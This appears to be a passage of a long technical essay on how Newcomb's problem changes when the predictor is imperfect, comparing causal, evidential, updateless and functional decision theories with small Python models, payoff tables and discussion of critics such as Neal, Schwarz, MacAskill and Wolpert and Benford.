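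The same gap appears in work that doesn't involve programs. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares decision theories by asking what a predictor would have forecast if somebody had set the agent's theory to CDT or to EDT. The paper considers it reasonable to assume that an accurate predictor is more likely to forecast two-boxing for a CDT agent than for an EDT agent, but the size of that difference is a further assumption. At one extreme, the agent's theory entirely determines the forecast, so a − b is 1 and the EDT agent earns $999,000 more than the CDT agent. At the other, the theory has no effect on the forecast, so a − b is 0 and the CDT agent earns $1,000 more.

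If an agent has a credence of 0.9 that each of many different programs like T will match it, and its mathematical intuition is well calibrated, about nine tenths of them will. But the figure isn't the accuracy rate of any one program, and it can change without new evidence from outside, because the agent may learn more about T just by thinking longer. Neal requires the accuracy figure to hold given everything the chooser knows, and here it does so only at a particular stage of the calculation.

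### Computing the same function

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a criterion for when a forecast depends on a decision. If two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. In their example, two calculators work on the same sum, and anyone who supposes a different answer for one must suppose it for the other too. A mere correlation doesn't count, such as calculators in Paris and Tokyo that both happen to be pink. Buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

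This criterion works well in the two extreme cases. If T computes the same function as S, an FDT agent supposes that both outputs change together, so it one-boxes. If T returns the same answer by coincidence, the agent supposes that T's output stays the same, so it two-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an ordinary predictor doesn't have to implement the agent's decision function itself, as long as it has an accurate mental representation of it, a sort of "twin" inside the predictor's mind. Neal takes this to mean that the predictor's model incorporates the same decision function as the agent, and thinks FDT may recommend two-boxing against some other kinds of predictor.

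The criterion is harder to apply when T agrees with S only nine times in ten. T might compute the same function as S on hardware that sometimes fails, which is the noise model again, or it might run flawlessly and compute a slightly different function. For example, a calculator that adds each column of digits correctly but never carries gives the right answer to 21 + 34 and the wrong one to 27 + 34. Strictly, it doesn't compute addition, so we can't use the criterion to decide whether its answer to 21 + 34 depends on what addition gives.

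Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had already described this difficulty in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the opponent does the same as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating then earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. At 90 percent agreement, the averages are 1.8 and 1.2. An agent that knows the rate of agreement should cooperate in both cases, but defecting becomes better if the rate falls below 75 percent.

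The rule "do what the agent does 80 percent of the time" refers to the agent, so its dependence on the agent is plain. Soares and Fallenstein then ask about algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and about agents who act on an imperfect model of it. A satisfactory theory would have to explain how the agent's output affects all of them, and they consider this difficult to do in general. They examine two partial versions of UDT:

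- The graphical version needs somebody to draw the logical connections first. Even a method that found every perfect copy of the agent would not produce the right graph for an opponent that matches it 80 percent of the time.
- The proof-based version finds related programs by itself, however well somebody has disguised them, as long as a proof exists. It has trouble when the outcome is random or when its axioms can't prove enough.

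An agent that used probabilities instead of proofs would have to calculate how likely each output of T is given that S returns 2. If S in fact returns 1, this condition has probability zero, so ordinary conditional probability is undefined.

### Schwarz's objection

FDT faces the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation called "true", which takes a logical statement, even a false one, and adjusts the agent's probabilities to what they would be if the statement were true. They write that it's not clear how to define such an operation. Their formula instead assumes that a graph of what depends on what is already given. They say that working out these dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

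The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. One of his main criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* is that FDT requires agents to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output from its real one, but doesn't explain how to calculate probabilities under that supposition. He has three more specific worries.

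1. Mathematicians who reason from a false supposition accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If S can't return 2, then supposing that it does implies that the box is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it holds a round square.
2. An agent that makes the supposition presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so the agent's adjusted degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability.
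3. If we suppose a different output for one problem, it is unclear whether the outputs for other problems stay the same. If they don't, an agent might choose an act here because of the advantages of a different act somewhere else.

The third worry applies to a program that matches S on some inputs. Suppose the predictor runs T on a problem slightly different from the agent's. If we then assume that S one-boxes on the agent's problem, the forecast changes only if S's output on the predictor's problem changes too, and FDT gives no rule for whether it does.

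Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that people comfortably reason about what would follow from a mathematical claim that may well be false, and that an FDT agent only has to answer a narrow range of such questions. This argument is more convincing for an exact call than for T. When the predictor runs S on the agent's own input, any reasonable way of supposing a different output also changes the forecast. With T, FDT's recommendation depends on the details of how to suppose a different output, and those details are missing.

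Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose something possible: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem." This works if the predictor wrote T after studying the agent, because the predictor would have written a different program for a different kind of agent. It doesn't help if somebody wrote T independently, because T would then have been the same whatever kind of agent was choosing. In that case the agent should two-box, even if T happens to compute the same function as S. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They reject it because the agent must also imagine that predictors would have responded to the new function, which brings back the original question.

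*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) tries to avoid impossible suppositions. It notes that the logical counterfactuals that FDT needs still have no good mathematical definition. Its agents are uncertain about their own policies and hold beliefs about how functionally similar other agents are to them. When such an agent considers an act, it updates its expectations about the others. For related_world(), this would make a and b ordinary conditional probabilities, which the agent can calculate if it assigns both of its acts nonzero probability. The drawback seems to be that the agent reasons much more like EDT, since anything that makes its act good evidence about T will raise a − b.

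### A program drawn at random

In *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, described earlier, Omega draws T at random, so its relation to S is a matter of luck. In a comment, the post's author suggests a simpler version without numbered programs. The agent is told only whether Omega drew its program, and Omega always runs the drawn program as if the answer were yes:

```
def random_world():
    T = random.choice(programs)
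    box2 = 1000000 if T("match") == 1 else 0
    seen = "match" if T is S else "no match"
    return box2 + (1000 if S(seen) == 2 else 0)
```

If the agent sees "no match", it should clearly take both boxes. On "match", three styles of reasoning that usually agree come apart.

- **Precommitment:** follow the policy that would have been best to commit to in advance. As the comparison of designs A and B showed earlier, that policy is to two-box even on a match.
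- **Functional:** choose as if for every place where the same function runs. Omega ran this very program on this very input, so one-boxing gives up $1,000 and gains a million.
- **Anthropic:** allow for the possibility of being the simulation. Omega's program always receives "match" and the player's program almost never does, so a program that sees "match" is almost certainly the one Omega is running. It should one-box to fill the box.

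The post's author thinks precommitment is closest to what UDT means, and finds its advice much more counterintuitive here than in any other problem of this sort. All three approaches give the same advice in Newcomb's problem, Parfit's Hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging.

One commenter reduced the problem to a set of two programs, S and a program that does the opposite of S on "match". Both two-box on "no match". Omega draws each with probability one half.

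| Omega draws | S one-boxes on "match" | S two-boxes on "match" |
|---|---|---|
| S | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The other program | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Average | $500,500 | $501,000 |

The box is full half the time in both columns. If S one-boxes on "match", the box is full when Omega draws S, and if S two-boxes, it is full when Omega draws the other program. So one-boxing doesn't make a full box more likely, and it costs $1,000 whenever Omega draws S, or $500 on average. The commenter thinks the intuition in favor of one-boxing is a bit of a cheat, because it depends on the assumption that S can increase the number of one-boxers in the set.

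We can see the effect of this assumption by holding the other program fixed. Suppose it two-boxes on "match" whatever S does. Then S earns $500,500 on average by one-boxing on "match" and only $1,000 by two-boxing. But if S two-boxed, the two programs would behave identically and the set would contain no one-boxer, so supposing a different output for S changes the mix of programs from which Omega draws.

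A full set of programs has no such imbalance, because it also contains the opposite twin. The twin is logically related to S too, because an agent that can read the twin's code can prove that the twin and S always give different outputs on "match". An agent that counts all the logical consequences of its output must therefore count the twin along with its own copies, and the two effects cancel. So even functional reasoning leads to two-boxing before the draw.

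The commenter who pointed out this "evil twin" adds that treating it differently doesn't help the agent, because the more complicated program needed to do so has an evil twin of its own. The commenter also says that the functional and anthropic styles assume that Omega drew the agent, while precommitment uses the original random draw.

The anthropic argument also depends on whose winnings the agent cares about. If Omega is running the agent, the million goes to whichever program is playing, which is almost certainly a different one. The same commenter says that an agent should one-box if it cares equally about the winnings of all programs. Another commenter adds that a running program doesn't know whether it is the player, the drawn program or both, and that each way of selecting a player creates a different problem with its own best strategy.

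The post's author accepted that precommitment is basically UDT1.1 but still found the disagreement weird. Dai's example for UDT1.1, in which two copies must give different answers, doesn't have this disagreement. Its copies never run on the same input, and the post's author thinks the functional and anthropic styles don't apply to it.

The evil-twin reply seems right for a UDT agent that wants money only for itself. It also shows why a uniform draw can't represent a good predictor.

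### Mostly S, sometimes something else

To get a useful predictor from random programs, we can let it run S some of the time. Suppose it runs S with probability w, and otherwise runs a program that is equally likely to give either answer. The agent doesn't learn which program ran. This is the coin form of the noise model with a random program in place of the coin, so the accuracy is

α = w + (1 − w)/2 = (1 + w)/2.

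As before, one-boxing is better when

w > K/M = 0.001.

An accuracy of 0.9 again requires w = 0.8.

We can also read w as a credence. An agent that has studied T might assign probability w to T being equivalent to S, and think that otherwise T is unrelated and returns 1 with probability r. Then a = w + (1 − w)r and b = (1 − w)r, so a − b = w. The table gives four ways to be 90 percent sure that T will forecast one-boxing if S one-boxes.

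| Credence w that T is equivalent to S | Chance r that an unrelated T returns 1 | Accuracy if S two-boxes | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 100% | $900,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 60% | $900,000 | $401,000 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10% | $900,000 | $901,000 |

One-boxing is better in the first three rows, although only the second describes a predictor with α = 0.9. One-boxing is better whenever there is more than one chance in a thousand that T is equivalent to S, so the agent doesn't have to know how unrelated programs usually behave. If T might also be a program that always does the opposite of S, the agent has to subtract the probability of that from w. With a 90 percent chance of equivalence and a 10 percent chance of opposition, the difference is 0.8, the same as for a random reversal. In the random-program problem,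 the two probabilities are equal, so the difference is zero.

A small value of w also removes most of the strangeness from the random-program problem. Suppose Omega deliberately runs S with probability w and otherwise draws from a set of N programs in which every program has its opposite. The agent again learns whether there was a match. One-boxing on a match now gains M − K whenever Omega deliberately chose S, and costs K whenever S came up by chance, so it is the better policy if

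w(M − K) > (1 − w)K/N,

or w/(1 − w) > 1/(999N). With a million programs, odds of about one in a billion that Omega singled out the agent are enough. The larger the set, the less likely a match is by chance, and the smaller the suspicion the agent needs to justify one-boxing when it sees one.

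## A predictor that relies on statistics about similar people

Insurers and lenders forecast what people will do from records of similar people, without running anything like a person's reasoning. A Newcomb predictor could work the same way. Suppose it sorts people into two equally common categories and keeps a table of how often people in each have one-boxed:

```
import random

one_boxers = {"A": 0.9, "B": 0.1}     # share of past one-boxers

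def table_world():
    category = random.choice(["A", "B"])
    box2 = 1000000 if one_boxers[category] > 0.5 else 0
    return box2 + (1000 if S() == 2 else 0)
```

S takes no input here because the agent doesn't know its category, and S runs only once, when the agent takes the boxes. If nothing in the table depends on S, the opaque box is full in category A and empty in category B whatever S returns. One-boxing earns $500,000 on average and two-boxing earns $501,000, so UDT recommends two-boxing. The recommendation doesn't depend on the size of the categories, because if the agent gives weight w to category A, one-boxing earns wM and two-boxing earns wM + K.

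Yet this predictor is right nine times in ten about people who one-box and nine times in ten about people who two-box. Suppose 100 people from each category play:

| | Category A | Category B | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 90 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get $0 each | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 each | 90 people get $1,000 each | $101,000 |

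The overall averages are the same as in noisy_world(), where UDT recommends one-boxing. But within each category, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

EDT uses the last column. An agent that doesn't know its category can treat its choice as evidence of which category it is in, since nine in ten one-boxers are in category A. Neal quotes the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend one-boxing by arguing that it has the better average return. They assume a 95 percent reliable predictor, and Neal notes that their argument works equally well at 51 percent.

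### How a table reaches a stated accuracy

Ahmed has described the version with 90 percent accuracy as science fiction. To show that ordinary methods could produce a real Newcomb problem, Neal designed a predictor that uses categories of people. The categories might combine several facts, such as people's birthplace, height and brain size, and whether they have taken a philosophy course. These facts don't have to cause anyone's choice. Height could help predict it simply because height is related to sex.

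Let wᵢ be the share of the population in category i, and let qᵢ be the share of that category who one-box. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for people in category i with probability pᵢ, its accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers are

α₁ = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

α₂ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ.

Forecasting whatever most people in a category do makes α₁ and α₂ equal only by chance. In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people are in a category where 5 percent one-box, and the rest are in a category where 55 percent do. This rule is right about 73.3 percent of one-boxers and 89.4 percent of two-boxers. The predictor has to randomize to make the two figures equal. If it always forecasts one-boxing for the smaller category and does so 13.9 percent of the time for the larger one, it is right about 77 percent of both one-boxers and two-boxers, the highest equal accuracy these categories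 allow.

In another of his examples, a tenth of the population is in a category where 40 percent one-box, and nobody else one-boxes. The predictor can achieve α = 0.9 by forecasting one-boxing for 90 percent of that category and about 4.7 percent of everyone else. It has to forecast one-boxing for most of the category, even though most people in it two-box, because every one-boxer is in that category.

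The predictor also needs reliable values for the table, and people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money. Neal's unscrupulous predictor instead tells a first group of people that it already has a certain accuracy, fakes the evidence, and records what they choose. If the resulting table is less accurate than claimed, the predictor tries again with a new group and a lower figure, until it can achieve the accuracy it announces. Neal concedes that the process might end at 50 percent, but thinks this unlikely. Twenty yes-or-no facts would create more than a million categories, so the predictor would need a statistical model to group people by their estimated chance of one-boxing.

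The closest thing to a test is an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), which Neal describes. They told 40 participants that a program had analyzed their answers to earlier questions, and that 92 percent of people who took one box had found the prize in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. There was no such program. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly classified 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Neal considers these figures overestimates, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people. Even 70 percent accuracy would be enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, but 90 percent would require much more informative categories.

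### What the chooser must not know

Accuracy based on categories is fragile because an agent may learn which category the predictor used. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) in which a game-show oracle is right 99 percent of the time, and a contestant says it asked only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. If she knows that nearly all such students two-box, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as it does when the boxes are transparent.

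More generally, someone who knows their category and the predictor's rule for it can calculate the chance of a full box. If that chance is 0.9, the forecast is right with probability 0.9 if they one-box and 0.1 if they two-box. At the other extreme, for someone who knows the whole table but not their own category, the accuracy is exactly the stated figure, whichever act they choose. People could plausibly not know their category if it depends on brain volume or gene variants, but not if it depends on age.

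People who know their category but not how others in it choose are between these extremes. Neal works through cases with a stated accuracy of 70 percent:

- If there are two equally large categories and the person has no reason to expect more one-boxing in either, the accuracy is still 70 percent for them.
- If one category has 80 percent of the population, the accuracy is 71.7 percent for someone who knows they are in it and 63.1 percent for someone who knows they are in the other.
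- With strong enough prior beliefs about what each category does, it can fall to 28.7 percent for a two-boxer in the smaller category.

Private knowledge can also change the predictor's accuracy for a particular person. Neal suggests that the predictor can limit this effect by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that apparently unusual traits are common within them.

This matters for EDT because its recommendation depends on what the act reveals. UDT recommends two-boxing in table_world() whether or not the agent knows its category, as long as S doesn't influence the table.

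### The smoking lesion

Philosophers usually study this conflict between evidence and influence with the "smoking lesion" problem, in which a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, even though smoking does not cause it. Susan enjoys smoking and wants to avoid cancer. Neal knows of nobody who disputes Ahmed's judgment that she should smoke.

Suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to her, that cancer is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the lesion always causes cancer. If 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of nonsmokers have the lesion, a simple application of EDT gives smoking an expected value of −$899,000 and abstaining −$100,000. Abstaining comes out $799,000 ahead, the same margin by which EDT favors one-boxing at α = 0.9.

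Defenders of EDT usually answer with the "tickle defense". If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, Susan can notice her desire, which is already evidence that she has the lesion. Whether she then smokes gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT permits her to smoke.

Neal changes the example to block this reply. Everyone now wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, and the lesion affects which decision rule people use. People with the lesion tend to follow a rule such as CDT, which recommends smoking. Since everyone wants to smoke, the desire is not evidence of the lesion, but the choice to smoke is, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd, because it would also have to promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. Neal answers that we can suppose everyone has heard of it. The philosopher Ellery Eells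 objected that a lesion couldn't change the rule that rational people use. Neal replies that decades of argument about Newcomb's problem show how often careful people get decision theory wrong.

To apply UDT, one must explain how the lesion could be connected to S. According to *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, a lesion that affects Susan's choice without changing what she wants must have partly determined her source code before she had any control over it. In UDT, the decision is what the code should return, so UDT discards the supposed correlation and recommends smoking. One commenter replied that reframing the problem to get the right answer "seems like cheating".

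The objection has some force, since discarding the correlation removes what made the problem difficult. But UDT can usually keep the correlation and still recommend smoking. If the lesion gives people a craving, the craving is an input to S, and the best policy is to smoke with or without it. If the lesion makes people more likely to run S, an agent that finds it is running S learns that it is more likely to have the lesion, but a different output from S would not change who has the lesion.

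The answer changes if the lesion's connection to S depends on what S returns. Suppose some process ran candidate decision programs on this problem and assigned those that chose smoking mainly to people with the lesion. That process would be a predictor that calls S, so UDT could recommend abstaining for the same reason it recommends one-boxing in noisy_world().

### From the lesion to the boxes

Neal argues that anyone who would smoke in the smoking lesion problem should also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor relies on statistics about similar people. In both problems, a common cause links the choice to an outcome that the choice cannot affect.

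In an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone and fills every opaque box if most people in the population one-box. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 90 percent or 10 percent, but not which. Someone who considers both equally likely, and sees themselves as typical, should be 90 percent sure after one-boxing that the boxes are full. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. But every participant finds the same amount in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The common objection that two-boxers end up poorer therefore doesn't apply here.

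In the standard problem with categories, one-boxers are richer on average. Neal explains this with a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, cooking, favorite books and much else. A predictor with access to church records or library loans is right 80 percent of the time. A resident about to take both boxes should expect the opaque one to be empty, but may not know why. The connection might be that people who have read *The Divine Comedy* choose differently from people who have read *Peer Gynt*. Neal thinks that if the resident knew every detail of the connection, two-boxing would clearly be right. Since that holds for each possible connection, it should also hold when the resident doesn't know which one is real.

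The philosopher John Pollock (2010) gave a similar argument, which Neal recounts. Suppose a gene explains the predictor's success, and you can take a test for it after the boxes are filled. Whatever the result, you would then take both boxes, so you should take both without the test. Ahmed replies that these are different decision problems, because your choice is evidence about what is in the box only before the test. One-boxing can therefore be right before the test even if two-boxing is right after it.

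Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it makes information harmful. In table_world(), an EDT agent expects $900,000 if nobody tells it its category. If it is going to take a test that reveals its category, it will two-box and can expect only $501,000, assuming that taking the test is not evidence about its category. It would therefore pay up to $399,000 to avoid a free test, just as it would pay for a blindfold when the boxes are transparent. A UDT agent would pay nothing to take or avoid the test.

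Under UDT, the weak point in Neal's argument is the claim that two-boxing is best whatever the connection between the agent and the people in the table. One possible connection is that they reasoned in the same way. The choices of people who ran S depend on what S returns, even though the agent's diet and library loans don't.

### When the people in the table reason as S does

Suppose a fraction f of the people in the agent's category faced the same problem and decided by running S or an equivalent program, and the others one-boxed at rate r. The table entry for the category is then f + (1 − f)r if S one-boxes and (1 − f)r if S two-boxes.

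If the predictor fills the box whenever the entry is above one half, S's output matters only when it determines whether the entry is above one half. For f = 0.2, this happens if r is between 0.375 and 0.625. One-boxing earns $1,000,000 and two-boxing earns $1,000 when r is in that range, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more otherwise. If f is below one half, an agent that doesn't know r and considers every value equally likely assigns probability f/(1 − f) to r being in that range, which is one quarter for f = 0.2. The agent should one-box if this probability is above K/M, which requires only about one person in a thousand in its category to reason as it does.

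UDT can therefore disagree with Neal even about the impersonal problem. When everyone in the population runs S, every box is full if S one-boxes and empty if it two-boxes. Neal notes that cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma may similarly do better on average than defectors if groups cooperate at different rates and people play against members of their own group. Neal still recommends defecting, because nobody can choose their group. This reason is convincing when the group's habits come from its climate or schooling, but much less so when every member is working through the same calculation.

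EDT doesn't need the other people to run S. It is enough that the agent's act is evidence about what they do, and another of Neal's examples measures how strong such evidence can be. Alice and Sue, two embezzlers from the same population, each choose separately whether to cooperate. Alice doesn't know what fraction of this population cooperates. She represents her uncertainty with a Beta(n, n) distribution, which is roughly what she would believe after seeing n people cooperate and n defect. Her own choice then counts as one more observation. If she cooperates, her probability that Sue does too becomes

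(n + 1)/(2n + 1),

and if she defects, it becomes n/(2n + 1). The difference is 1/(2n + 1).

The same numbers apply to a predictor that picks one earlier person at random from the agent's category and predicts that the agent will do what that person did.

| n | Earlier cases this is equivalent to | Full box if the agent one-boxes | Full box if it two-boxes | EDT's advantage for one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
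| 1/8 | 1/4 | 90% | 10% | $799,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | $332,333 |
| 10 | 20 | 52.4% | 47.6% | $46,619 |
| 100 | 200 | 50.2% | 49.8% | $3,975 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50.05% | 49.95% | −$1 |

With n = 1, the agent starts out considering every rate of one-boxing equally likely, and given its own choice, the forecast has only a two-thirds chance of being right. For that chance to reach 90 percent, the agent must already believe that nearly everyone in its category chooses the same way, without knowing which way. After about 1,000 observations split evenly between one-boxing and two-boxing, the agent's own choice adds too little evidence about the rate for EDT to recommend one-boxing. UDT's recommendation would change with the number of observations only if they were also evidence of how many of those people reason as the agent does.

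Neal uses an election to show how evidence about similar people can lead to strange recommendations. You are conscientious and support the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people are conservative. Your decision to vote suggests that other conscientious people will vote too, which would hurt your candidate, so EDT recommends staying home. Under UDT, this is a reason to stay home only if the conservatives' decisions depend on the same calculation as yours.

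### Does the advice jump?

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objected that FDT treats statistical regularities very differently from predictions, although no sharp line separates them. Suppose a physical condition like the lesion affects both whether people one-box and whether their box is full. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose somebody checks for the condition and fills the box accordingly. MacAskill expected FDT to switch to one-boxing because there is now a predictor, and he found it arbitrary that adding one person should change the recommendation.

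FDT's own criterion, whether something computes the agent's decision function, answers this part of the objection. A person who only checks for a lesion doesn't compute it, so FDT should recommend two-boxing in both cases.

MacAskill's second example, which is harder to answer, is a series of mechanisms that begins with the bare lesion and becomes slightly more complicated at each step until it ends with a full simulation of the agent. FDT recommends two-boxing for the lesion and one-boxing for the simulation, so a tiny physical change somewhere in between must reverse its recommendation. Abram Demski replied that every theory that picks the best option has such tipping points. CDT's recommendation can also reverse after a tiny change in the odds of a coin that determines which of two causal structures is real.

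A mixture of the two methods shows what happens near a tipping point. Suppose the predictor runs S with probability w and reverses the result one time in ten, and otherwise uses the table from table_world(). It is right 90 percent of the time for every value of w. UDT's expected advantage for one-boxing is

0.8wM − K.

| Probability w of running S | UDT's advantage for one-boxing | EDT's advantage for one-boxing |
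|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.00125 | $0 | $799,000 |
| 0.01 | $7,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.5 | $399,000 | $799,000 |
| 1 | $799,000 | $799,000 |

The advice reverses at w = 0.00125, but the two acts are worth the same there and the difference grows gradually on either side, so an agent that picks the worse act near that point loses almost nothing. The same holds if the predictor uses only one method and w is the agent's credence that this method is simulation.

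This doesn't fully answer MacAskill. His mechanisms don't switch at random between a table and a simulation, and an agent might know exactly how each one works. For a mechanism in the middle of the series, somebody still has to decide whether its output would change if S returned something else, and FDT has no rule for deciding this, just as it has none for the calculator that never carries.

### Accuracy as a bare correlation

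Some formal treatments state how often the prediction and the choice agree without specifying how the predictor works. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) writes Newcomb's problem in a small programming language with two main operations. One draws a value at random. The other, OBSERVE, discards every possibility that fails a condition. A final step rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

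Their imperfect predictor is right 80 percent of the time, and the boxes hold $1 and either $10 or nothing. In Python, the program is roughly:

```
def observed_world(act):
    while True:                                # repeat until a run survives
        prediction = random.choice([1, 2])
        choice = random.choice([1, 2])
        chance = 0.8 if prediction == choice else 0.2
        if random.random() < chance and choice == act:
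            box2 = 10 if prediction == 1 else 0
            return box2 + (1 if choice == 2 else 0)
```

The prediction and the choice start as two independent fair coin tosses, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. The accuracy condition then keeps four fifths of the runs in which they match and one fifth of the runs in which they differ.

| Prediction | Choice | Probability of occurring and surviving | Payoff |
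|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 1/5 | $10 |
| Two-box | One-box | 1/20 | $0 |
| One-box | Two-box | 1/20 | $11 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 1/5 | $1 |

Of the surviving runs in which the agent one-boxes, four fifths pay $10 and the rest pay nothing, for an average of $8. Of those in which it two-boxes, one fifth pay $11 and the rest pay $1, for an average of $3. With a perfect predictor the averages are $10 and $1, so the predictor's errors reduce the advantage of one-boxing from $9 to $5. For a predictor that is 90 percent accurate and the standard amounts, the same method gives the familiar averages of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

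The 80 percent in this program equals the accuracy α only because the prediction starts as a fair coin toss. The OBSERVE step multiplies the odds that the prediction matches the agent's choice by four, so the resulting accuracy depends on the initial odds. If the predictor initially forecast one-boxing a tenth of the time, it would end up predicting about 30.8 percent of one-boxers and 97.3 percent of two-boxers correctly.

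Di Lavore and colleagues hope that a proper formalization will dispel confusion about such puzzles. Their program makes the arithmetic clear, but it compares averages after conditioning on the choice, which is EDT's method, so using the language settles the dispute by assuming one side's rule. The program doesn't represent any way of filling the box. If somebody actually canceled and replayed games until one passed the test, the choice would affect which games survived, and even CDT would recommend one-boxing. If the predictor instead used a table of two equally common categories of people, with one-boxing rates of 80 and 20 percent, an observer would again find averages of $8 for one-boxing and $3 for two-boxing. But if the table doesn't depend on S, the expected payoffs under UDT are $5 for one-boxing and $6 for two-boxing.

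### Two Bayes nets

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, argue that the two sides of the debate are playing different games. A Bayes net is a way of breaking a joint probability into factors, each of which gives the probability of one variable, possibly depending on others. If y is the choice and g is the prediction, there are two ways to do this:

- P(y, g) = P(g | y)P(y). The predictor fixes how the prediction depends on the choice, and the player sets the probability of each choice. Wolpert and Benford call the player who reasons this way Fearful. With an accurate enough predictor, Fearful one-boxes.
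- P(y, g) = P(y | g)P(g). The predictor fixes the probability of each prediction, and the player sets the probability of each choice independently of it. They call this player Realist. Realist two-boxes, because the second box then always adds $1,000.

They prove that the two descriptions conflict for any accuracy above one half. Suppose α = 0.9 and the player one-boxes half the time. Then the prediction and the choice are both one-boxing with probability 0.45 and both two-boxing with the same probability. So the player one-boxes 90 percent of the time when the prediction is one-boxing, but only 10 percent of the time when it is two-boxing. This contradicts Realist's assumption that the choice is independent of the prediction. For any player who sometimes chooses each act, independence would require α² = (1 − α)², which means α = 1/2.

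Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's problem is badly posed until someone specifies the game being played, and that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. The second conclusion is too strong. The nets conflict at any accuracy above one half, but Fearful prefers one-boxing only when the accuracy is above 0.5005.

Their proof also has an exception for players that always make the same choice, such as a deterministic S. That choice is trivially independent of the prediction, so the two nets can describe the same probabilities. For an S that one-boxes, both nets can give a probability of 0.9 that the box is full. If S returned 2 instead, that probability would stay at 0.9 under Realist but fall to 0.1 under Fearful. This is the disagreement about b that arose with a related program T, and a proof about joint probabilities can't resolve it.

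Responding to a version published in 2011, Neal rejects the idea that the problem has two readings. A reading that makes the prediction independent of the choice removes the predictor's skill, which is the point of the problem. Neal adds that a two-boxer doesn't need that reading, because the prediction can depend statistically on the choice without the choice causing it, and CDT uses the probability of a full box before conditioning on the act. This seems the better account of two-boxing, because table_world() is a consistent program in which the prediction and the choice are correlated and the second box still adds $1,000 in every run.

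Wolpert and Benford also point out that their analysis contains no variable for time. It would be the same if the "predictor" acted after the player, and even if it simply watched the choice. They present this as a clarification, but it also means that the mathematics cannot distinguish a forecast from a report. Three very different mechanisms can each be right nine times in ten, whichever act the agent chooses:

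| How the box gets its contents | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy watches the choice and reports it wrongly one time in ten | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| The predictor runs S and reverses the result one time in ten | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| The predictor uses a table that doesn't depend on S | Two-box | One-box | Two-box |

The second row assumes that the CDT agent is sure it is not the simulation, and the third assumes that the agent doesn't know its category. EDT gives the same advice in every row because it uses only the joint probabilities. Applying CDT also requires knowing whether the choice comes before the box is filled, and applying UDT requires knowing whether anything that fills the box depends on what S returns.
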